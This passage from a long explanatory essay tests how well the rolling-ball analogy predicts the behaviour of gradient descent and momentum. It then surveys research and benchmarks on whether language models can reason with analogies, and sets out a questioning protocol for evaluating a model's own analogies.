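The last row is the easiest to overlook because the ball has nothing that corresponds to the step size. A ball moves continuously and responds to every change in slope, whereas gradient descent measures the slope at one point and then jumps a distance that depends on the step size.

### Six predictions

Someone who knows how balls roll could derive at least six predictions:

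1. The ball starts by moving downhill.
2. It stops in a nearby hollow, which may not be the deepest.
3. It picks up speed on a long, even slope.
4. It overshoots the bottom of a bowl and rocks back and forth.
5. It never climbs higher than the point where someone released it.
6. If there is friction, it always settles in a bowl.

The first adds nothing, because it is part of the definition of gradient descent. The third and fourth depend on speed, which has no counterpart in the algorithm, so the comparison doesn't support them.

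The last two depend on energy. *Convergence rates for the Heavy-Ball continuous dynamics for non-convex optimization* (2021) defines the total energy of an idealised ball as its height plus half the square of its speed. Friction reduces this total and nothing adds to it, so the ball can't climb above its starting height and eventually stops. *Heavy Ball Momentum for Non-Strongly Convex Optimization* (2024) proves that in a bowl whose sides rise at least as fast as a parabola, the ball approaches the bottom exponentially fast. But according to *Stochastic Heavy Ball* (2016), a ball whose friction fades too quickly may never settle.

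This argument works only for continuous motion. No law of energy prevents a jump from landing higher than it started. An evaluator should therefore doubt the fifth and sixth predictions before doing any calculation.

### Plain gradient descent in a bowl

The simplest bowl is f(x) = kx²/2, where x is the position and k is the curvature, which says how quickly the sides steepen. The slope at x is kx. With step size s, gradient descent moves from x to x − skx, so

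x(next) = (1 − sk)x.

Every step multiplies the distance from the bottom by the same number. The table shows the results for a step size of 0.1, starting from x = 1.

| Curvature k | Multiplier 1 − sk | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 |
| 10 | 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 15 | −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 |
| 20 | −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| 25 | −1.5 | 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 |

At k = 1 the parameter creeps towards the bottom like a ball in honey, and at k = 10 it gets there in one step. At k = 15 it still converges, but it crosses the bottom on every step because the steps are too long, not because it has built up speed. At k = 20 it jumps between two points forever, and at k = 25 it diverges, with the loss rising from 12.5 to 28.1 to 63.3.

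Gradient descent settles in this bowl only if sk is less than 2. The main prediction, that gradient descent always settles in a bowl as a ball with friction does, is therefore false. A reader also can't work out from the ball that the remedy is to take smaller steps. Halving the step size to 0.05 at k = 25 changes the multiplier to −0.25, so the parameter converges quickly.

The analogy of a walker in the fog explains more if the writer specifies how long each step is. Suppose the length is proportional to the slope underfoot. In a steep, narrow valley, each step lands the walker higher up the opposite side, where the ground is steeper, so the next step is longer. A reader could predict the divergence from this without algebra. ChatGPT's version leaves out the step length, so a reader couldn't make that prediction from it.

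### Adding momentum

The ball fits a different algorithm better. In 1964 the mathematician Boris Polyak proposed what people now call the heavy-ball method, which adds a fraction β of the previous move to each new step:

x(next) = x − s × slope + β(x − x(previous)).

The previous move now corresponds to the ball's speed, and 1 − β, the share of that move lost at each step, to friction. In *Why Momentum Really Works* (2017), Goh retells the "popular story" in which plain gradient descent is a man walking down a hill and momentum is a heavy ball rolling down it. He says the story isn't wrong but fails to explain much of what momentum does.

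It does explain the third prediction. On an even slope, plain gradient descent takes equal steps. With momentum at β = 0.9, the second step is 1.9 times as long as the first, and the third is 2.71 times as long. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto give the limit as a terminal velocity of 1/(1 − β) times the plain step, or ten times here. The fourth prediction also holds, since momentum makes the parameter rock back and forth even at k = 1.

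Momentum of 0.9 also restores convergence at k = 25. Starting from rest, the positions are 1, −1.5, 0, 1.35, −0.81, −0.73 and so on, with the swings shrinking by about 5 per cent a step. The second step shows why. From −1.5, the slope alone would move the parameter 3.75 to the right, to 2.25. But the previous move was 2.5 to the left, and momentum carries over nine-tenths of that, or 2.25, so the net move is only 1.5 to the right and the parameter lands on the bottom, at 0.

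Few people would predict this from a ball, since extra inertia seems more likely to worsen overshooting. The fifth prediction also fails here. The first step takes the loss from 12.5 to 28.1, although a ball released from rest cannot climb above its starting height. *Non-monotone Behavior of the Heavy Ball Method* (2018) describes an energy-like quantity that falls at every step of the heavy-ball method, but only for certain combinations of step size and momentum.

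The limit on sk rises from 2 to 2 + 2β, or 3.8 when β is 0.9. With a step size of 0.1, the method therefore converges for curvatures below 38. At k = 40 the positions diverge (1, −3, 5.4, −8.64), and the comparison fails again.

In bowls of other shapes, it can fail even within the limit. *Provable non-accelerations of the heavy-ball method* (Goujaud, Taylor and Dieuleveut, 2023) constructs bowls in which the method cycles through the same few points for ever. *The Optimal Rate Constant of Heavy-Ball Momentum on Smooth Strongly Convex Functions* (Hernanz, 2026) gives an example with a single parameter. The bowl has one lowest point, but its curvature varies by a factor of 100. Polyak's formulas for such a bowl give a momentum of about 0.67. At the steepest curvature, sk is 3.31, just under the limit of 3.34. Released from rest at 1, the parameter moves to 0, −1, −0.49 and back to 1, stays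 there for one step, then repeats the cycle for ever. A real ball with friction would settle at the bottom of the same bowl.

How much faster a heavy ball gets down also depends on the shape of the bowl. Take a bowl with two parameters that curves 25 times as sharply in one direction as in the other. By Goh's formulas, the best plain step size reduces the error by about 8 per cent a step, and the best combination with momentum eventually reduces it by about a third a step. Momentum's advantage in such bowls grows without limit as the ratio of curvatures increases. But Hernanz proved that if the bowl may have any smooth shape within the same range of curvatures, momentum with the best fixed settings can guarantee only about four times the speed of plain gradient descent.

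### Hollows and local minima

The second prediction is the most useful for a beginner. Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point, so it can stop in a local minimum, a hollow that is lower than its surroundings but not the lowest point overall. The picture of a hillside with several hollows shows that reducing the loss at every step doesn't always lead to the lowest possible loss, which someone who has read only the definition might not realize.

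The prediction fails when a hollow is too sharp for the step size. A ball stays in a sharp hollow as readily as in a gentle one, but plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 can't settle in a hollow whose curvature at the bottom is 25, because each step increases any small distance from the bottom by half. It leaves the sharp hollow and may settle in a gentler one. With momentum, the parameter can also coast through a shallow hollow, as a fast ball would.

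### Real networks near the stability limit

The failure at sk = 2 matters because developers usually train close to it, as Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. They trained networks, mostly image classifiers, using every training example at each step, and measured the curvature in the steepest direction. The curvature rose until it reached about 2/s, then hovered there. The loss jumped up and down over short periods but kept falling over longer ones.

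Neither the ball nor the simple bowl predicts this, because a ball would settle smoothly and in a fixed bowl the parameters would diverge once the curvature passed the limit. In one run with a step size of 0.01, the curvature passed 200 and the parameters began to swing across the steepest direction, as the formula predicts. After about 215 steps the swings were wide enough to make the loss spike, but it then began to fall again. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) cites a proof that the swings themselves reduce the curvature. This can happen because the curvature of the loss, unlike that of a fixed bowl, changes as the parameters move.

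The formula for momentum also applies. When Cohen and colleagues added momentum, the curvature rose to the higher limit, (2 + 2β)/s, and levelled off there.

Using steps small enough to stay below the limit is possible but slow. In one comparison, it took 3,700 steps instead of 1,000. In another network, the curvature rose from 6.3 to about 2,228 when the researchers followed the slope almost continuously, so staying below the limit would have required a step size under 0.0009.

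Developers train language models differently, on small batches of text and with methods that rescale each parameter's step. Two studies disagree about how often this training runs near the limit. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found it there at all three batch sizes tested with a 150-million-parameter model. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from models of up to 787 million parameters and found that training near the limit was common, but stopped when the batches were small or after developers had cut the step size enough.

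The disagreement arises partly because the studies used different tests. Cai and colleagues tested whether slightly longer steps would cause divergence in a local approximation of the loss. Meterez and colleagues also varied the batch size, which let them detect instability caused by the randomness of small batches. Both studies used models far smaller than today's leading ones, so it is uncertain how far the results extend.

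Researchers also disagree about how useful it is to think of the loss as a bowl. Meterez and colleagues replaced the true loss with a bowl fitted at one moment in training, then continued training on the bowl. Late in training, the bowl predicted the fall in loss to within 10 per cent for as much as a tenth of the run. Bowls fitted in the first half usually failed almost at once. Cai and colleagues found that the loss always curved downwards in some directions, like a saddle. Meterez and colleagues had deliberately left this downward curvature out of their bowls, so both findings can be true.

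A valley may be a better picture than a bowl. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* describes a river between steep walls, where most of the lasting progress is along the river. A reader who imagines the parameters bouncing between the walls while drifting downstream can see how the loss can fluctuate and still fall in the long run.

### A hollow rival

Suppose a chatbot writes instead: "Training a neural network is like a sculptor freeing a statue from a block of marble. With each careful stroke, the form hidden within emerges." This analogy sounds at least as insightful as the rolling ball.

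The sculptor comparison fails the opposite-result test because the same correspondences (sculptor and algorithm, stroke and update, statue and trained network) explain convergence and divergence equally well. If the loss falls steadily, the sculptor is removing what doesn't belong. If it diverges, the sculptor has struck too hard and shattered the block. If it jumps about but falls in the long run, the sculptor is making rough cuts before the fine ones. The comparison also has nothing that corresponds to curvature, so a reader can't use it to work out why a step size of 0.1 works at k = 1 and fails at k = 25.

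A defender of the sculptor analogy could specify in advance that heavy strokes break marble. The analogy would then correctly imply that training can fail if the steps are too large, which the ball analogy does not imply. But that reading is no more natural than the opposite one, that a master's bold strokes free the statue sooner. Other definite readings are false. For example, a sculptor can't put marble back, but gradient descent can reverse an earlier change to a parameter, and does so at every step when k is 15.

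The ball analogy can mislead readers more than the sculptor analogy about whether training settles at k = 25. If the ball makes a reader who thought settling and diverging equally likely 80 per cent sure that the parameter will settle, that reader loses 1.32 bits under the logarithmic scoring rule. A reader who sees that the sculptor gives no guidance loses nothing. The ball is still the better explanation overall, because its predictions are definite enough to check and some are new and true.

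### Results and verdict

The table's second column is a judgement about what readers would expect from the definition alone, and a survey could change it. The third column applies to plain gradient descent.

| Prediction | Expected without the ball? | Support from the mapping | Plain gradient descent | With momentum 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts by moving downhill | Yes | Strong | True, though a long step can land higher up | Same |
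| Stops in a nearby hollow, perhaps not the deepest | Probably not | Strong | True if the curvature there is below 2/s | Often true, but can coast through shallow hollows |
| Speeds up on an even slope | No | None: no speed | False | True, up to ten times the first step |
| Overshoots and rocks back and forth | No | None: no speed | False if sk is below 1; above that, long steps cause it | True except in very shallow bowls |
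| Never climbs above its starting height | Perhaps | None: motion is not continuous | True in a simple bowl if sk is at most 2 | False at k = 25 |
| Always settles in a bowl | Perhaps | None: motion is not continuous | False: in a simple bowl, only if sk is below 2 | False: in a simple bowl, only if sk is below 3.8; can cycle in others |

The rolling ball explains gradient descent with momentum when the steps are short, meaning that the step size s times the curvature k is well below 1 in every direction. In that range it correctly predicts that the process will build up speed, rock back and forth and eventually settle. It also works for plain gradient descent in that range if the writer adds that the ball is in honey, and its most valuable prediction there is that training can stop in a local minimum. When the steps are long, the analogy misleads readers about whether training will settle,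 and many real networks train with steps close to that length. A writer who uses it should add that gradient descent jumps instead of rolling, and that in a steep enough valley each jump lands higher than the last.

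## Finding out whether a language model can reason with its own analogy

Unlike a textbook, a chatbot that compares gradient descent to a rolling ball can answer questions about the comparison. An evaluator can use the answers to find out whether the model can derive anything from its analogy or has only repeated a familiar one. Benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) give some idea of what to expect, but they mostly measure how well models handle analogies that people wrote, so the evaluator also has to question the model about its own.

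### Letter strings and altered alphabets

The longest-running dispute is about the kind of letter puzzle that Copycat solved. If *abcd* changes to *abce*, what should *ijkl* change to? Most people answer *ijkm*.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 undergraduates. They also invented a test that asks for the missing digit in a grid. If the rows are 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank, the missing digit is 6. GPT-3 beat the average student on both tests. The students clearly beat GPT-3 only at comparing stories. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve analogies without being trained on them.

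Critics suspected that GPT-3's training data contained similar puzzles. In 2023 Damian Hodel and Jevin West tested the model with a scrambled alphabet that begins *x y l k w b f z t n* and ends *p d i c s e*. In this alphabet, if *bfzt* changes to *bfzn*, then *pdic* should change to *pdis*. Solving this should require a general idea of "next letter" rather than a memory of the usual alphabet. GPT-3 did much worse than people on most kinds of puzzle.

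Melanie Mitchell, one of Copycat's designers, raised the same objection with Martha Lewis in early 2024. Their full study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), tested about 800 people along with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Lewis and Mitchell changed features of each test that should not matter to anyone who understands the analogy.

| Test | People | GPT-4 |
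|---|---|---|
| Simplest letter puzzles, average over all alphabets | 75% | 45% |
| Digit grid, last cell missing | 72% | 81% |
| Digit grid, random cell missing | 77% | 48% |
| Digit grid, symbols instead of digits | 70% | 79% |
| Choice of story, right answer listed first | 78% | 100% |
| Choice of story, right answer listed second | 78% | 72% |
| Choice of story, right answer reworded | 70% | 72% |

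The result with the moved blank is the most informative, because moving the blank requires no new knowledge and GPT-4 could say where the blank was. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference, so GPT-4 did not fail at everything unfamiliar. The story results are weaker evidence because there were only 18 sets of stories.

Before that full study appeared, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to the critics in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that a scrambled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and that language models were bad at counting. They therefore let a version of GPT-4 write and run code to look up the positions. It then solved 40 of 60 puzzles that used neighbouring letters and 30 of 60 that used letters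 two places apart, about as many as people did. It gave an accurate explanation of the rule with every correct answer.

They also found that 23 of its 50 errors followed a different but valid rule. In one puzzle, *xklyw* changes to *xylkw*. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the scrambled alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. For *hrqaj*, sorting gives *jrqah* and swapping gives *haqrj*, but the researchers counted only *jrqah* as correct.

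Lewis and Mitchell answered that people can see which letter follows *b* in a scrambled alphabet without knowing that *b* is the sixth letter. When they asked GPT-4 for the next or previous letter in such an alphabet, it was almost always right. They also objected that the code turned the puzzles into arithmetic, which Hofstadter and Mitchell had deliberately excluded.

Both sides were partly right. GPT-4 could evidently find many of the rules once it had help with positions, so its failures did not show that it was completely unable to reason by analogy. But it often failed to use the information it had for finding neighbouring letters, which is a serious weakness in a system that explains things to people. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) found a similar pattern with GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on other altered tasks, such as arithmetic in base nine, where 7 + 5 is 13. The models did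 better than chance on most of these tasks but worse than on the usual versions.

### Newer models on a scrambled alphabet

The best models have since largely mastered these puzzles. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, November 2026) tested five models on 1,200 scrambled-alphabet puzzles each.

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Letters two places apart |
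|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People had scored 51.5 per cent on the harder puzzles in the earlier study, so only GLM-5.3 did worse. GPT-5.4 scored 89.3 per cent on the easier puzzles even at low effort, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. Language models no longer generally fail when someone scrambles the alphabet.

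The study used one alphabet and puzzles with a single rule. It also reused the benchmark from the 2024 reply, which has been public for more than two years, so some models may have trained on it. Using an unpublished alphabet would be a better test.

The low scores also need careful interpretation. Three of the five models scored lowest on puzzles that involved repairing a sequence with one wrong letter when the letters were two places apart. Kimi-K3 got 48 per cent of these right, GLM-5.3 got 7 per cent and Qwen3.8-27B got 3 per cent. Long and colleagues accepted only one answer to each puzzle and did not analyse the errors. In the 2024 reply, GPT-4 with code had missed all ten puzzles of this kind, each time by following a valid alternative rule. Some of the newer models may also have followed valid alternative rules.

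### Stories with misleading resemblances

Letter puzzles have few relations and no causes. In 1993, Gentner and two colleagues wrote a test that depends on causes, and researchers still use it. In one item, a principal raises his own salary but says there is no money for the teachers, and a teacher burns down the principal's office in revenge. The solver then has to choose between two stories about a sailor who wants leave. In the first, the captain announces his own holiday and makes everyone else stay aboard, so the sailor blows up the captain's cabin in revenge. In the second, the sailor attacks the cabin out of impatience, and the captain announces his holiday afterwards. Both stories have much the same events, but only the first has the same causes as the story about the teacher.

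In *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models*, Inani, Kabra and colleagues (2025) ran each of the 18 items 100 times. GPT-4o chose correctly 82 per cent of the time, and the larger of two Llama 3.1 models did so 85 per cent of the time, the same as people. When the models first wrote themselves hints about the causes, their scores rose to 88.5 and 91.5 per cent.

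These scores don't show that the models compared causes. The researchers also used BERT, a much simpler language model from 2018, to measure how similar the texts were overall. Choosing the more similar story gave the right answer for 14 of the 18 items. This may be because, as Lewis and Mitchell had noticed, the right story often follows the original sentence by sentence and the wrong one does not. Of the four language models, only GPT-4o-mini tended to do worse on the items that were harder for people. A model can therefore match people's overall score without solving the problems the way they do.

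### Mappings between scientific systems

Two other benchmarks are closer to the analogies that teachers use. SCAR contains 400 pairs of scientific systems, and the solver has to match their parts. In one item, which compares breathing to an engine, oxygen corresponds to fuel, the lungs to the combustion chamber and the breathing muscles to the piston. *Teaching Through Analogies* (Barakat and Kochmar, 2026) tested 12 models, mostly small or older ones, and the best matched every part correctly in 78 per cent of items. GPT-4 did so in 62 per cent of items in 2023, and people did so in 86 per cent.

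The task is easier than it sounds because the solver receives both lists of parts, and three parts on each side can be paired in only six ways. A solver can also earn full marks for a misleading analogy. SCAR pairs an engine's fuel with the body's oxygen, but food is the better counterpart, because the body uses oxygen to release energy from food much as an engine burns fuel with oxygen. A student who learned SCAR's mapping might think that oxygen itself supplies the energy.

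ParallelPARC, a set of 310 analogies between processes, lists the relations in each analogy as well as the parts. One item compares an erupting volcano to an exploding boiler and matches the pressure building inside each. It also matches magma heating underground water with steam heating the liquid in the boiler, although in most boilers a burner heats the water and produces the steam. People had checked these analogies, so evidently a consistent mapping can pass such a check even when it includes a doubtful statement about one of the two things compared.

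### ARC-AGI and far analogies

ARC-AGI is a series of tests of abstraction. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The third version is a set of interactive games without instructions, so the solver has to discover the goal as well as the rules.

Scores on these tests have risen quickly. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent on the second version. When the ARC Prize Foundation published *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the leading models scored under 1 per cent. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes the foundation's results for November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent on the second version. On the third, it scored 70.3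 per cent with the standard set-up and 100 per cent with one adapted for OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the third version with the standard set-up.

These results show that the best models can infer an unfamiliar rule from very little evidence and act on it. The tests don't measure whether a model's explanations have content, because they score performance on grids and games, and nobody has to learn anything from what the model writes. Still, if a leading model can't draw a simple prediction from its own analogy, these results make a general inability to handle abstract rules an unlikely reason.

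In *ARCANA*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) argue that ARC-AGI mostly tests near analogies, in which the solver compares visible features such as colour and position. Their 200 puzzles use similar grids, but the cells represent real things. In one puzzle, teal cells stand for ice, red for hot water and blue for cold water. Ice melts only where it touches hot water, and the resulting cold water fills as many cells as the ice and hot water that formed it. Someone who thinks of melting ice can work out these rules quickly.

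Eighty undergraduates got 58 per cent of their answers exactly right at the first attempt, and at least two people solved 93.5 per cent of the puzzles. With 12 attempts per puzzle, GPT-5.2 solved 48 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro 29 per cent, Grok 4.1 Fast 19 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 7 per cent. All four models are older than those with the high ARC-AGI scores, and they ran at their default reasoning settings, so the gap with people may be much smaller now.

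The study also recorded what real thing each solver had in mind. People who named a suitable one were more likely to answer correctly (a correlation of 0.39). In puzzles about pulleys, Gemini always recognised the pulley and solved 67 per cent, while GPT-5.2 never recognised it and solved none. But one author graded all the answers, and a solver can complete a puzzle without using its analogy. For example, one puzzle represents Kepler's second law, which says that the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. A solver can complete it by noticing that the number of purple cells stays the same, without thinking of planets.

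### Choosing an analogy and using one

In most of these tests, someone else has found a good analogy and the solver only has to recognise or complete it. A model that explains a subject has to find a source, decide which relations carry over and draw conclusions from them. It may find a good source but draw poor conclusions.

In an informal trial, Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 a problem in which a doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays, but a ray strong enough to do so would also destroy healthy tissue. GPT-3 first suggested injecting a source of radiation into the tumour. When given a story about a general who sends small groups of soldiers along several roads to avoid setting off mines, it suggested aiming several weak rays from different directions. It also matched the general with the doctor and the army with the rays. The problem is famous, so the solution was probably in GPT-3's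 training data, but GPT-3 produced it only after it was given the story.

In the second trial, GPT-3 read a story about a genie who moves jewels from one bottle to another. It then had to work out how to move gumballs to a bowl that was out of reach, using objects such as a walking cane and a cardboard tube. It mostly proposed elaborate methods that could not work. Yet when the researchers asked how the story resembled the problem, it listed all the main correspondences. The researchers attributed the failure to GPT-3's poor understanding of physical objects rather than to its understanding of the analogy. Whatever the cause, being able to list the correspondences did not enable GPT-3 to solve the problem.

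*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why this surprises people. It describes a concept as a rule that sorts examples into valid and invalid ones. No exam can check every example, but people misunderstand concepts in only a few regular ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku. An examiner can therefore choose a small set of examples such that anyone who sorts them correctly will also sort all the others correctly. A model may misunderstand concepts in ways that no person does, so it can sort the whole set correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

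"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, one of which was analogy itself. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. But even with concepts they had defined correctly, they failed about 40 per cent of the time when asked to write an example or edit one to fit, and misjudged whether an example was valid about 28 per cent of the time, where guessing would have been wrong half the time. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

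Newer models probably do better, and people can also recite definitions they can't apply. The study is still a good reason not to accept a list of correspondences as proof that a model can use them. A model asked what the sun stands for in the solar system analogy for the atom may be repeating a definition.

### What a model encodes and what it answers

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of its answers. They train a probe, a small program that tries to read a particular piece of information from that activity. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with ordinary questions on two ranking tasks.

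The first task was to find stories that illustrate the same proverb, such as one about a business owner and another about a village presenter who both became stronger through hardship. Some of the wrong stories resembled the first one on the surface. The second task was to find phrases with parallel constructions in Augustine's Latin sermons, such as "health might be wounded, life might die". A score of 1 means every right candidate ranked above every wrong one.

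| Method | Stories | Sermons |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of small Llama 3 models | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Questions to small Llama 3 models | 0.35 | 0.17–0.18 |
| Questions to GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Questions to Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Distance between phrases alone | not tested | 0.98 |

The researchers read the gap for the sermons as a sign that Llama encodes the parallels but can't use them when it answers. The last row suggests a simpler explanation. Parallel phrases usually stand close together, and a rule based only on distance did better than any probe of the model's activity. The probes could have picked up each phrase's position, which the questions hid by presenting the phrases in random order. For the stories, which are closer to explanatory analogies, the probes found nothing that was missing from Llama's answers.

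Outside researchers can't probe GPT-5.2 or Claude in this way because the developers don't release the models' weights. A probe may also find information that the model never uses. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do with an analogy therefore still has to ask the model questions.

### Questioning a model about one analogy

The table lists five questions to ask a model that has compared carbon dioxide in the air to water in a bath. The same steps apply to any analogy with a definite mapping.

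| Step | Question | Answer that uses the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Emissions fall by a tenth but still exceed removal. Going by the bath alone, what happens to the level? | It keeps rising, but more slowly |
| Change one relation | Suppose more water drains out the fuller the bath gets. What happens if the tap runs steadily? | The level rises and then settles |
| Rename the objects | Dax enters a vem through a pell and leaves through a torb. Less enters than before, but still more than leaves. What happens to the amount of dax? | The same as in the first step |
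| Find the limits | Name something the bath implies that is false of the air. What would we observe instead? | A bath empties in minutes with the tap off, but carbon dioxide takes far longer to fall |
| Scramble the mapping | The tap stands for removal and the drain for emissions. Explain how the comparison works. | It doesn't, because more removal would then raise the level |

The evaluator should ask each question in a fresh session and paste in the analogy as if someone else had written it. In the original conversation, the model can copy its earlier answers or adjust new ones to match. The evaluator should also repeat each question several times, because answers vary, and change the order of any options, because order affected which stories GPT-4 chose.

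**Predictions.** A model can predict correctly without using the analogy, because it may have learned the answer from climate science. One check is to ask the same question in sessions that don't mention the bath. If the answers are the same, the analogy may have added nothing. A better check is to ask about a case where the analogy gives the wrong answer. For example, the rolling ball implies that gradient descent will settle in a steep bowl, but with long steps it diverges. If a model is told to reason only from the ball and answers "it diverges", it has used what it learned about gradient descent. The studies of GPT-3's gumballs and of concepts that models can define but not apply both support asking for predictions, though neither tested analogies that a model had written itself.

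**A changed relation.** This step applies Woodward's what-if question to the source. The evaluator changes the relation that is supposed to produce the model's answer and checks whether the answer depends on it. If the model still says that the level rises for as long as the tap runs, it has probably repeated the usual account of the bath. Work on scrambled alphabets and base-nine arithmetic supports this step, because it exposed weaknesses that the ordinary versions of those tasks did not reveal. The best models now do well on the scrambled alphabets, so the evaluator should invent a change instead of taking one from a published test.

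**New names.** A model that uses the relations in its analogy should still be able to reason with it when words like "bath" are replaced with invented ones. The evidence for this step is mixed. Replacing letters with symbols lowered the older GPT models' scores, but replacing digits with symbols hardly did, and rewording the stories lowered people's scores too. The evaluator should first check that the model understands the new words, for instance by asking where dax leaves the vem. Otherwise, a failure may show only that the question was confusing, which was the complaint about counting.

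**Limits.** Textbooks often list the limits of a stock analogy, so a model may be able to recite them. Reciting is harder when the question is what someone would observe where the analogy fails. For the ball analogy, a good answer is that the loss can rise from one step to the next when the steps are too long. None of the benchmarks measures this ability, so the only argument for this test is that it requires a prediction that could be wrong.

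An evaluator can also scramble the analogy's mapping and see whether the model defends it, which none of these benchmarks tests. This step follows from the idea that a good analogy rules something out. A model that has learned to look for tricks may reject any mapping, so as a control the evaluator should present the correct mapping in the same words in separate sessions and see whether the model accepts it. Some swaps are harmless, such as exchanging two planets in the solar-system analogy.

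If the model defends both versions, it may be accepting whatever the user says, or the analogy may have no definite mapping. Trying a similar swap on an analogy that does have one helps to show which. If the model rejects the scrambled version of the bath analogy but readily explains why a company's chief executive is its heart, its brain or its stomach, the fault is in the company analogy.

### Why failure shows more than success

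A model can pass without using the analogy. It may answer from other training data on the subject, reproduce a textbook's discussion of the same comparison, or give the answer the evaluator seems to want. Repeated failure on a question the model has interpreted correctly has fewer possible explanations.

Suppose a model that uses its analogy would answer a question correctly 90 per cent of the time, and a model that only recites the analogy would answer correctly 60 per cent of the time from what it already knows about the subject. A correct answer then multiplies the odds that the model uses the analogy by 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6), while a wrong answer divides them by 4 (0.4 ÷ 0.1). These numbers are invented, but a correct answer is weaker evidence than a wrong one whenever a model can often answer correctly without using the analogy. The problem grows as models improve, because a model that knows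 more about a subject needs the analogy less.

The evaluator can get stronger evidence of reasoning by choosing questions that a reciting model would get wrong, such as those with a changed relation. If a reasoning model would pass 90 per cent of the time and a reciting model only 20 per cent, a correct answer multiplies the odds that the model is reasoning by 4.5. Five correct answers are weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because a model that recognises the bath analogy in one question will probably recognise it in the others.

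A model's failure can also be misleading. GPT-4 did much better on scrambled alphabets once it could look up positions with code, so an evaluator should simplify the question and ask again before concluding that the model can't use its analogy. Even if it can't, the analogy may still be good. The model may have copied it from a textbook, and a reader who knows how a bath fills can still learn from it.

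## Rating analogies with human judges and with language models

Questioning a model about each of its analogies takes time. Most researchers instead show the analogies to people, or to another language model, and ask for scores. A score records what the rater thinks of an analogy, but it can't replace prediction gain because the rater never has to answer a question about the target.

### Seven criteria

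In *Long-Form Analogy Evaluation Challenge*, Bhavya, Palaguachi and colleagues (2024) invited researchers to write programs that score analogies. They drew up seven criteria to test the programs against human ratings. The examples come from their instructions to raters.

| Criterion | Question | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Target comprehensiveness | Does it cover the most important details of the target? | Photosynthesis is like a tree eating sunshine |
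| Accessibility | Which learners would find it familiar and easy? | DNA replication is like backing up a computer file (suits only older students) |
| Source accuracy | Are the facts about the source true? | Worker bees circle a queen who stays still, as planets circle the sun |
| Target accuracy | Are the facts about the target true? | Photosynthesis takes place in mitochondria |
| Mapping soundness | Is the connection logical or far-fetched? | A computer is like a sandwich because both can sit on a desk |
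| Coherence | Do the sentences belong together? | Learning is like climbing a mountain, and fish swim in schools |
| Repetition | Does the same sentence or source keep coming back? | The nucleus, the electrons and the protons are each like the solar system |

Several of these criteria would expose a misleading analogy, but none covers what the analogy predicts. The instructions give a comparison of the brain with a computer top marks for mapping soundness because both process information, store memories and can receive too much input. These three similarities have no stated relation to one another, so a reader would struggle to derive anything new about the brain from them.

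Another example compares the planets to children on a merry-go-round and says that those nearer the centre go round faster. It loses one mark out of four for source accuracy, because everyone on a merry-go-round takes the same time to go round. The error is more serious than a one-mark deduction suggests, because a reader who knows merry-go-rounds would infer that every planet has the same length of year.

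Bhavya and colleagues adapted "repetition" from one-to-one correspondence and "coherence" from parallel connectivity, but their criteria are much weaker than the originals. The paragraph comparing a company to a living body would probably get full marks on both, even though the chief executive corresponds to the brain and also to the heart.

### Two measures of agreement

If raters disagree about an analogy, its average score may say more about who happened to rate it than about the analogy. Krippendorff's alpha compares the raters' disagreement with the disagreement that would remain if someone shuffled their scores at random:

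α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

The agreement coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. At 0.34, raters disagree about two-thirds as much as they would if their ratings were shuffled at random. On an ordered scale, ratings of 1 and 3 count as a larger disagreement than ratings of 2 and 3.

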